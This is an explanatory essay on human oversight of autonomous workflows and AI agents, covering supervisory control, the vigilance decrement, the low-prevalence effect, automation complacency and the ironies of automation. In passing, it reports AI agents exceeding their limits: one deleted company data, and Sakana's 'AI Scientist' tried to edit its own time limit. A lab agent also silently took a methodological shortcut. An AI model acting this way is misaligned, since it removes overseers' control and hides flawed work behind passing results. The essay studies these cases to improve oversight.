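# Intervention and accountability in supervised autonomous workflows

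## What a supervised autonomous workflow is, and what responsibility means in it

A supervised autonomous workflow is a task of many steps that a machine carries out while a person monitors it and can intervene. Examples include an airliner on autopilot, a refinery under computer control, and a car that steers itself while the driver watches the road. A newer example is the AI agent, a language model connected to tools, which plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal. The supervisor is the person assigned to monitor the workflow, approve its steps or stop it, whatever their job title. An intervention is any act by the supervisor that pauses, stops, corrects, redirects or reverses the work.

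The supervisor of an autonomous workflow has to judge when stepping in is worth the interruption. When the workflow causes harm, as it did when an AI agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS, people also have to work out who should be held responsible. The two problems are connected because it is hard to blame someone for a failure she could not have noticed or stopped.

### Supervisory control

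The engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues studied this arrangement as supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy) describes it as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Much of the early thinking concerned undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of how deep they could go, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked alone, so engineers put a modest computer between the operator and the arm.

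In one experimental system of that period, the operator recorded commands for an arm to unscrew a nut by gripping it, turning it half a revolution and pulling. If the pulling force exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm turned it again. The operator started the sequence and watched, and she could take back control at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

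Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, summarise Sheridan's account of the supervisor's job in five functions: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring the automatic action, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result what to do better next time. With an AI agent, teaching means configuring it and writing its instructions. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has published a version of the list that adds a sixth function, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. The addition is sensible because a supervisor may notice that something is wrong long before she knows what the problem is.

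Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale of automation with ten levels, which later authors restated in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
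| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for supervision. At level 5 the system waits for the person to agree before it acts, while at level 6 it acts unless she objects in time.

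A single number is a crude description of most real systems, however. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees, from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A coding agent, for instance, may be highly automatic in the early functions, reading every file in a project and diagnosing a fault without asking anyone, but propose a repair and wait for permission before changing any code. The four functions are based on a simple model of how people process information, and they are used well beyond aviation. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, uses them to sort the tasks in which automation can support an operator. Parasuraman and colleagues also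 warned that automation changes people's work and doesn't simply reduce it, as when a pilot who no longer steers has to monitor the system that does.

### An AI agent at work

A biology laboratory case shows how these ideas apply to an AI agent. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork with a team that tests agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one experiment, fruit flies moved about while a small light switched on and off, and tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every video frame. The agent had to compare the flies' movement with the light on and with it off.

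The language model turns a goal like this into a plan. Here, a sound plan was to average each fly's speeds separately for the two conditions, average those figures across the flies, and write a summary. Software around the model then carries out the plan through tool calls, which are requests to read a file, run some code or save a result. The agent may revise its plan as the results come back. The workflow ends with an output and, if the system keeps one, a trace, which is the recorded sequence of steps, inputs, tool calls and results.

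The output in this case was a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the team's tolerance. But when the researchers reviewed the procedure, they found that the agent had skipped the averages for individual flies and used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom the study calls Ryo, judged the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

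Passi and Singh call the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The gap exists because the user delegates both the work and the choice of how to do it. She cannot tell from a sensible-looking result which choices the agent made.

A person can intervene in such a workflow at several points, each with its own drawbacks. Before the run, she can specify the method, restrict the files and tools the agent can access, or set a budget. Ryo's team compared a minimal prompt, which gave little more than the goal, the data and the desired output, with a maximal one that added intermediate steps and helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt used more tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of a run. The maximal prompt may also have given the agent the solution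 it was supposed to find.

Once there is a plan, the workflow can stop at a checkpoint until a person has reviewed the plan. It can also stop at an approval prompt, a request for the supervisor to allow or refuse one proposed action. A biologist who read the averaging code at this stage could have seen that it used only one fly's data. During execution, she can watch the trace and halt or redirect the agent. Once there is a result, she can inspect the output and the trace, reject the work, order another run, or roll back changes.

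Ryo's team acted at the last of these points, running the agents under fixed conditions and examining the records afterwards. That is reasonable for a test, which can be run again if a problem is found late, but much less reassuring when a tool call has already sent a payment or erased the only copy of a file.

### Approving steps and watching with a power to stop

People often call all of this having a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers different jobs. Passi and Singh report a narrower use, in which a person in the loop approves or completes parts of the work, while a person on the loop watches for failures and interrupts when necessary. A person in command governs the broader consequences of using the system.

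Requiring a supervisor's approval takes more time than having her monitor the workflow, but it protects against her absence. If she does nothing, for example because she has left the room, a workflow that needs her approval stops at the next prompt, while one she only monitors continues, even through a step she would have refused.

Neither approving every action nor occasionally reviewing the overall pattern is satisfactory for a fast agent. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she is still making the decisions one at a time and gains little by delegating. Occasional reviews keep the benefit of delegating but are too coarse to protect commitments such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. Frequent prompts can also cause approval fatigue, the habit of clicking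 "yes" without reading.

A common compromise is escalation, in which the agent works alone but passes certain decisions to a person. Baum and colleagues build on this by proposing that the person who delegates the work should first set out a "normative agenda", meaning the rules, constraints and values under which the agent operates and the conditions under which it must escalate. Afterwards she inspects the logs and refines the agenda. In Sheridan's terms, the supervisor does less monitoring and more planning and teaching before the run, and more learning after it.

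They want so much in writing because delegation to a person relies on things an agent lacks. A new assistant picks up an office's unwritten rules through training and conversation, and a manager can ask her whether she understands why something matters. With an agent, no comparable exchange reliably corrects a misunderstanding. The proposal is a philosophical argument, not the result of a trial, and it requires the supervisor to foresee a good deal. The fly experiment suggests that this is difficult, because a biologist would write "average each fly separately" into the rules only if it had occurred to her that an agent might do anything else.

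### Four conditions of effective oversight

A person can be part of a workflow without having the means to supervise it. Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight. The supervisor must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, observe enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails.

Knowledge covers the agent's capabilities, its limits and how it tends to go wrong, so that the supervisor knows where to look. The researchers caught the proxy fly because they reviewed the procedure even though the numbers had passed, and because they knew that variation between flies mattered scientifically.

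Observation means being able to interpret the work as well as see it. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log was 7,230 words long. Users could inspect every step, but few would read a log that long to check one short answer.

A well-chosen cue can be more useful than a full record. For another task, on how flies move their legs, Ryo used a simple plot of the left and right leg tips. The two lines should alternate when a fly walks, so a glance is enough to tell whether something has gone badly wrong. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is off by one frame, which can happen if the agent moves data between two programming languages that number frames differently.

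Control includes limits on tools and data, required confirmations, and prohibitions on particular actions. A supervisor has little control if the agent can rewrite these limits when they get in its way. When Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, in 2024, some experiments exceeded the time allowed. The system tried to edit the code to extend the time limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster.

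Timely intervention means pausing, redirecting, revising, rolling back or shutting down before errors accumulate. It depends on the other conditions, since a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders nevertheless tend to concentrate on intervention, and sometimes control, and give too little attention to knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

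That finding rests on interviews, close fieldwork and the particular systems examined, so it does not measure how common the imbalance is across the industry. The four conditions also lack thresholds. Someone has to decide how much knowledge is "adequate", and the answer will differ between a laboratory and a bank. The framework is still useful for checking any assignment of supervisory duty, because it distinguishes the power to intervene from the ability to use that power well.

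### What "responsible" can mean

After a failure, people ask who was responsible, and they may be asking several different things.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought the harm about. It requires no fault, so a broken valve or a piece of software can have it. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as checking a list before approving it, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Moral blame is the judgement that someone acted wrongly and had enough knowledge and control to have acted otherwise. Legal liability is the duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it, and the law can impose it on a party that nobody would blame. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to another party, such as a regulator, a board or a court, that can judge it and impose consequences. A person may give a full account and not be blamed.

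These can all fall on different parties. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to merge duplicate patient records overnight. The agent merges the files of two women with the same name, and one of them receives a drug she is allergic to. The agent's action was a cause of the harm. A night clerk had the role of checking each merge, and she approved this one. Some weeks earlier, she had told her manager that the number of approval prompts had grown tenfold, too many for her to open the records behind them. He did nothing, and most people would place much of the moral blame on him. The hospital owes the patient compensation if the country's law makes it liable for the safety of its records. The chief executive has to explain the event to the health regulator, which can impose conditions on the hospital.

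Changing one fact can shift one kind of responsibility without shifting the others. If the clerk had had plenty of time and approved the merge without looking, she would deserve some of the blame, but the hospital would still owe the compensation. The four conditions of oversight matter mainly for deciding blame. In the original story, the clerk could formally refuse the merge but had no practical way to see what she was approving.

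Baum and colleagues give a slightly different account of responsibility. They argue that a person who delegates a task to an agent has a duty to set its terms carefully before the run. If harm follows, she also owes the people affected an explanation of her reasons, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. Unlike blame, this moral demand doesn't require wrongdoing, and it is separate from any legal duty to pay. The idea fits the research-group leader well because she both writes the agent's rules and reviews its work. It is harder to apply in the hospital, where the manager sets the terms and the clerk sits at the screen. The argument from an earlier opportunity for precaution applies much more readily to the manager than to the clerk.

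## Why attention fails when people watch for rare faults

A supervisor with enough time, good training and a clear view of the work may still miss the fault she is there to catch. Psychologists have studied three causes: people get worse at detecting faults the longer they watch, they are more likely to miss kinds of fault that seldom appear, and they check a machine less once it has worked well for a while. These causes tend to occur together because a good autonomous workflow runs for a long time, seldom fails and is usually right. Distinguishing them is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

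### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved round a blank dial in regular steps, and the observer had to report an occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour of a two-hour session, and more slowly after that.

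Later experiments with many other displays found that people's ability to detect rare signals declined in the same way, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. At least half of the eventual loss usually occurs within the first 15 minutes. However, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that one person's performance rarely follows the smooth group average, so a rule that relieves everyone after half an hour will be too late for some people.

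An observer can miss a signal because she can't tell it from the background, or because she half-notices it and decides that it isn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities using the hit rate H, the share of real signals that she reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless events that she reports as signals. If z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, then:

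- sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the observer is better at telling signals from harmless events. A higher c means she wants more evidence before she reports anything.

In many vigilance experiments, false alarms fall along with hits, which suggests that observers become more cautious about reporting but see as well as before. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that sensitivity declines only in very demanding conditions, such as when signals are faint, events come quickly, or observers must compare each event with something in memory. A person following an AI agent's trace as it runs may well face such conditions, because the steps come fast and she has to remember the plan, but none of these experiments used a task like hers.

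Researchers still dispute why the decline happens. In 2008 Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching is hard, stressful mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the brain can restore it. As this view predicts, the decline can be steeper when the task is harder, and steeper still when people are short of sleep. People also find such tasks tiring, which early boredom theories could not explain, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

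The rival view is that the work is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so the mind drifts. People do report more unrelated thoughts as a session continues. They sometimes do better on an easy watching task when they are given a second task as well, and making the task more varied can also help. A tired supervisor needs a rest if her attention has run out, but may need more to do if it has drifted.

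Newer theories try to explain both sets of results. In the resource-control account, the supply of attention stays the same but people's control over it weakens, so more of it goes to daydreaming. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, a 2022 test of this idea, found that vigilance and executive control declined together, although Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation as relatively small. In the opportunity-cost account, people unconsciously keep weighing the value of keeping watch against whatever else they could be doing.

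Rewards improve detection during a watch, but only briefly, which offers a partial test of why attention fails. If people had exhausted a limited supply of attention, money should not restore it, and if they had merely lost interest, the improvement should last longer. It seems likely that effort and motivation both matter.

Peter Hancock has raised a more basic objection, that the decrement arises largely because laboratories make people watch things they have no reason to care about. A study of mammogram reading, where a miss could be fatal, gives this some support, since it found no fall in sensitivity over time. But Hemmerich and colleagues also cite declines among drivers supervising automated cars and people doing military surveillance, so better motivation evidently doesn't remove the problem everywhere.

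### Why people miss what they rarely see

Rarity causes misses even when nobody is tired and nothing disappears from the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in a vigilance test come and go, while a radiologist's image stays up until she moves on. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They were also much quicker to answer that nothing was there when tools were rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with X-ray images of baggage, and searchers missed 20% of the targets at 50% prevalence and 46% at 2%.

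*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion was much stricter, by 1.80 on a standardised scale where 0.8 counts as large, but their sensitivity barely differed. The estimated shift is probably too large. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished, and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

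The searchers may also have noticed more than they reported. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to find tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them had a key that reversed their previous answer. People without the key missed 10% of the tools when half the searches contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. People with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference small enough to be chance. They had often noticed the tool just after pressing "absent" out of habit.

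This is encouraging for designers of approval prompts, because giving people a few seconds to withdraw an approval would add little delay. This option probably helps most with fast, repetitive decisions. Fleck and Mitroff's searchers answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. In 2009, however, Van Wert, Wolfe and a colleague found that people searching simulated baggage still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

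The best evidence from professional work comes from a breast-screening clinic. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the clinic's ordinary workload over nine months, so slowly that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The 14 radiologists who shared the reading missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

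Applying the two formulas to the average rates in these studies gives a rough idea of what changed:

| Study | Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and Mitroff, no correction key | 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no correction key | 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |
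| Evans and colleagues, clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The people searching for tools changed only their criterion, which became stricter. The radiologists became stricter too, but they also seem to have been somewhat worse in the clinic at telling cancers from harmless cases. Rarity may therefore not explain the whole difference, and interruptions or other ordinary features of a working day could account for some of it. The calculation can't settle this, because the groups of readers differed and the gap in false alarms could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their two settings differed in more than prevalence, and explain that a perfect comparison is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer.

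*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar pattern. Newly trained officers checked five sets of bags, with many weapons in the fourth and few in the others. They detected weapons better in the fourth set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

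How often each kind of fault occurs matters, as well as how often faults occur overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A supervisor who often corrects an agent's small formatting errors may be no better prepared for a rare fault such as the agent deleting a database.

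A stricter criterion is reasonable if the searcher only wants to make as few mistakes as possible. When one case in a hundred is dangerous, there are 99 harmless cases for each dangerous one, so she should demand evidence 99 times as strong as she would if half the cases were dangerous. But it is a bad policy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

### Complacency and automation bias

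In the experiments described so far, people did all the detecting themselves. A supervisor usually works with a machine that does some of it, and how well the machine has performed affects how closely she looks.

In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people a simulated flying task. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Those with the constant system caught roughly a third of its failures, while those with the variable system caught roughly four-fifths. When people had nothing to do except monitor the engine, they caught nearly all of the failures. So the participants could see the failures, but with other work to do they had stopped looking often enough, especially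 when the system's reliability was constant.

Psychologists call this lapse in attention complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual definition, in which a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than she should and performance suffers as a result. Complacency affects experts as well as novices. The paper also describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

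Automation bias is the closely related habit of relying on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students in a simulated cockpit an automated aid that signaled when a gauge needed attention. Others had only the gauges. The students were told, correctly, that the gauges were always right and the aid usually was. When the aid failed to signal a real event, students who had it responded only about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for those without it. Missing these events was an error of omission. When the aid signaled a problem that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, which was an error of commission.

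Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined the two ideas in 2010. They argued that both come from how people distribute attention. A busy person looks at the automated task less often, or looks at the right gauge without noticing that it contradicts the machine. The habit grows stronger during each stretch without a failure and weakens for a while after one. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* also reports that both problems grow when workload is high.

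Complacency can add to the vigilance decrement, but the two are distinct, because someone can be wide awake and still not check the machine. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* suggests that operators' minds may wander when a system is very reliable, because it seems to work without them. But in the experiment in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, people's minds wandered about as much whether the automation was reliable or not.

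### When is less checking a mistake?

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" because it implies that the supervisor has done something wrong. A supervisor watching several displays has to divide her attention, and it makes sense to check the unreliable ones often and the reliable ones seldom. If a reliable system fails between two checks, she will miss it even though her strategy was the best available. If a warning shows for ten seconds and she checks that display once a minute, as often as its record justifies, she will miss five out of six such warnings.

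According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers have often measured complacency by whether people missed a failure or responded too slowly. This is a serious problem for much of the research, because these measures can't distinguish a careless supervisor from a sensible one who was unlucky. The 1993 flying experiment has this weakness because it counted the failures people caught, not how often they looked for them. Accident investigators face the same difficulty, since they know which display mattered and the supervisor didn't know at the time.

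To tell complacency from a sensible monitoring strategy, a researcher has to record when people look and compare this with a standard set beforehand, based on the machine's known reliability, the seriousness of a miss and the other work waiting. Changing the conditions would also help, because a supervisor with a sensible strategy should check more when she learns that the machine has become less reliable or that a miss would be more serious, while a complacent one would check no more than before.

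In a 2008 study, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and recorded how much information each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. People opened less than they needed to verify the aid's advice, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially little. This is better evidence of complacency than a count of misses. But full verification is a lot to expect of someone with other work to do, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that busy people often consciously decide to rely on a machine they know to be imperfect.

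### Which remedies work

Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback all improved detection, and later studies found that rest restores at least part of the performance lost during a long watch. Rotating supervisors should therefore reduce the vigilance decrement, but it will do much less to prevent misses caused by rarity. Fleck and Mitroff prompted their searchers to take a break after every 200 pictures, and those without a correction key still missed 31% of the rare tools. Feedback can even worsen the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, presumably because most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

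Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that people who oversee AI agents work in rotation and be trained to recognise signs of fatigue. Their position paper draws on older research and does not test these measures on agent supervisors.

The most promising way to help people notice rare faults is to plant additional ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that was present in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either in one block or scattered through the session, improved detection in the original displays, and false alarms stayed rare. The scattered displays all contained a T. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one. Planted faults will therefore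 help a supervisor catch the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant, but may do little for other kinds.

Many airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in simulated breast screening, planting cases worked no better than having two people read each image.

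Several plausible ways to help people find rare targets have failed. Becker and colleagues list forced delays before answering and live eye-tracker feedback showing which parts of a picture the searcher hadn't examined. Filming people made them more accurate overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity, and studies of using two searchers have had mixed results. Incentives seem to help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same, although prevalence still influenced them more than reward did.

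Researchers have tested other remedies against complacency. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience the aid's failures during training. Those participants checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and that two-person crews did no better than individuals. It is easier to teach people to question a machine's advice than to notice when a warning is missing. In 1996, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught more of the machine's failures after doing the automated task themselves for ten minutes in mid-session.

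Making people answerable for their work can also help, depending on what they must answer for. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students that they would have to justify some aspect of their performance afterwards. Those accountable for overall performance or accurate decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, had no such benefit. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show whether the effect would last through months of quiet shifts. It does suggest that employers who judge supervisors by how quickly they clear approval prompts should not expect careful checking.

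## Why people take over badly from a machine they have only watched

A supervisor who notices a fault may then have to steer the car, steady the plant or finish a half-done job by hand. She starts from a worse position than someone who had been doing the work all along, because her skills may have faded and she may not know what state the work is in.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the problem in a five-page paper about industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft. Many designers thought of the human operator as unreliable and wanted to remove her from the system. But they still left her the tasks that they couldn't work out how to automate. The argument can be put in four steps:

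1. The designer automates whatever he can specify in advance. The operator watches the machine and takes over in abnormal conditions.
2. Taking over requires practised skill. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings back and forth. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again.
3. It also requires current knowledge. Someone running a plant by hand carries in her head a set of predictions about what it will do next and what she will do about it. This takes time to build up, and manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.
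4. An emergency allows no such preparation. Something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload, just when she has less skill and more to do.

An operator who has only watched an automated plant has to take over a job that only someone already in control could do well. Her lack of practice also makes the fault harder to diagnose. When a reading swings after she takes over, she can't easily tell whether a fault in the plant or her own misjudged correction caused it.

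Asking the operator only to watch and to call someone more senior doesn't help much, since the senior person will be out of practice too. The operator also can't properly check the machine. The company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and takes more into account than she can, so she can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For instance, a controller that keeps opening a valve to make up for a leak will hold the level in a tank steady until the valve is fully open.

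Bainbridge matched the remedies to the time available. If stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response will be fast enough. If a reliable automatic response isn't possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. In other cases, operators can gain time with responses they have drilled on a realistic simulator. They could also control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as particular responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

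The paper supports its argument with scattered studies of process operators and does not test the whole chain. Its second and third steps also imply different timescales. Skill should fade over months or years without practice, while knowledge of what the machine is doing now can be missing after a few minutes, even in an expert who practised yesterday. A refresher course would help only with the loss of skill.

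### Losing track of the situation

Psychologists usually call a person's knowledge of what is happening now "situation awareness". The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. A driver might see brake lights, understand that the traffic ahead is stopping, and realise that she will reach it in four seconds.

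People can perceive a fact correctly and still misunderstand it. Endsley lists the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 as a possible case. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, so their entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute.

A supervisor is out of the loop when they have lost track of what the system is doing and are slow to take over as a result. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using stored knowledge. When the program failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide what to do, and slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

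The participants had perceived the information about as well as people working by hand but understood it less well, so Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was a shift from active to passive processing, not just a lapse of attention. This explanation is plausible, and it is worrying for designers because it means a supervisor can look at every screen she is supposed to and still be unprepared.

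It is less certain how much situation awareness affects performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between the two. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised an earlier synthesis by Endsley for selecting statistically significant results, which makes an association look stronger than it is. Even an accurate figure would not show that awareness improves performance, since skilled operators are likely to be more aware of the situation and also better at the task for other reasons.

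### The trade-off between routine work and failures

If passive watching causes the trouble, people should cope worse when a machine stops the more it had been doing. Christopher Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In 2014, Wickens, Linda Onnasch and two colleagues tested it by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the machine does more of a given function, or goes beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing actions and carrying them out.

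They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means that the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
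| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped in routine work but made breakdowns harder to handle. The fall in reported workload was not statistically reliable. These numbers measure how consistently the experiments found a difference but are a poor guide to its size, because a significant difference within an experiment counted the same whether it was small or large.

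Performance after a breakdown fell most when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. Among the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that people keep their understanding of the situation up to date by choosing actions themselves. On this view, a programmer who reads an AI agent's diagnosis and chooses the repair herself is better prepared for the agent's failure than one who approves its proposed repair.

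However, the figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same laboratory. The boundary may be less sharp in other tasks. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber found that people recovered worse from a failure when the machine had been carrying out the actions, but were more aware of the situation when it had been choosing among the options.

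A simpler aid can make people better or worse at noticing when more advanced automation fails. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), people in a simulated air-traffic task used a higher degree of automation along with highlighting that drew their attention to aircraft that might come into conflict. The results suggest that reliable highlighting can help people catch a failure of the more advanced automation. When both failed, people noticed the failure less often, apparently because they had been relying on the highlighting to tell them where to look. A backup is therefore most useful if it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the system it backs up.

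### Does it happen to experts?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore looked for the trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a power plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures with no automation or one of three degrees of it, and had to cope when a relief valve stayed open. More automation didn't make them worse at handling the failure, and their situation awareness went up. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

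Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who support the lumberjack effect, objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the valve had failed, not the automation. A computer that is still guiding operators through a procedure may well help them deal with a broken valve. The trade-off concerns what happens when the computer itself stops or gives bad advice.

They also disputed the rise in awareness. The questionnaire asked operators how important various plant readings were, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. Operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, a result Jamieson and Skraaning had given little weight.

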